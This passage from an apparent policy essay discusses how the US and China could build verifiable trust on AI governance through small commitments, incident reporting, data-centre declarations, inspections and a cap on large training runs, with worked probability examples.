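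If records from trade and territory are poor guides, the two governments could start building a better one with small promises about AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests following the 2024 nuclear statement with official talks on other military uses of AI, and bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages.

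Easy promises would build such a record very slowly. Suppose a state that would honour a halt keeps an easy promise 99 percent of the time, and a state that would break one keeps it 97 percent of the time. If a partner starts at 50 percent confidence that the state would honour a halt, ten kept promises should raise that only to about 55 percent. One broken promise should change it more, from 50 percent to 25, because the less trustworthy state is three times as likely to break it.

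Reporting an embarrassing incident is harder. If a trustworthy state would do it 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 60 percent, three honest reports should raise a partner's confidence that the state is trustworthy from 50 to 77 percent. But the partner sees only the reports that arrive. A year without reports may mean that there were no incidents, or that somebody covered up several. The channel will contribute to a useful record only when the partner can compare the reports with what it learns from the press or its own intelligence agencies.

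Declarations of large data centres would be easier to check. Each government could give the other a list of its sites, and the other could compare it with those it had already found by satellite, without revealing which ones it knew about. A state that left out a known site would damage its credibility before either side had stopped any training. Each country could then admit inspectors to one data centre, and later accept a six-month cap on the largest training runs. The cap would be the first real test, because companies on both sides would have to give up something they wanted.

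A government could take some of these steps alone, but restraint does little good if other countries can't see it. When the United States gave up biological weapons, Soviet scientists assumed it was lying. If an American company let Chinese inspectors confirm that its chips weren't training a new model, Beijing would have evidence that a speech can't provide. The risk is that the inspectors would also learn other things during the visit.

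A government could keep small early commitments only to cheat on the last one, and trust may take longer to build than the pace of AI development allows. The early steps may be more useful for developing inspection methods than for building trust, since a trial at one data centre would show what inspectors can and can't detect, whatever either government intends.

The two countries have also made their AI dialogue part of their trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it, as the dispute over arms for Taiwan interrupted the nuclear talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to decide the future of their tariff truce.
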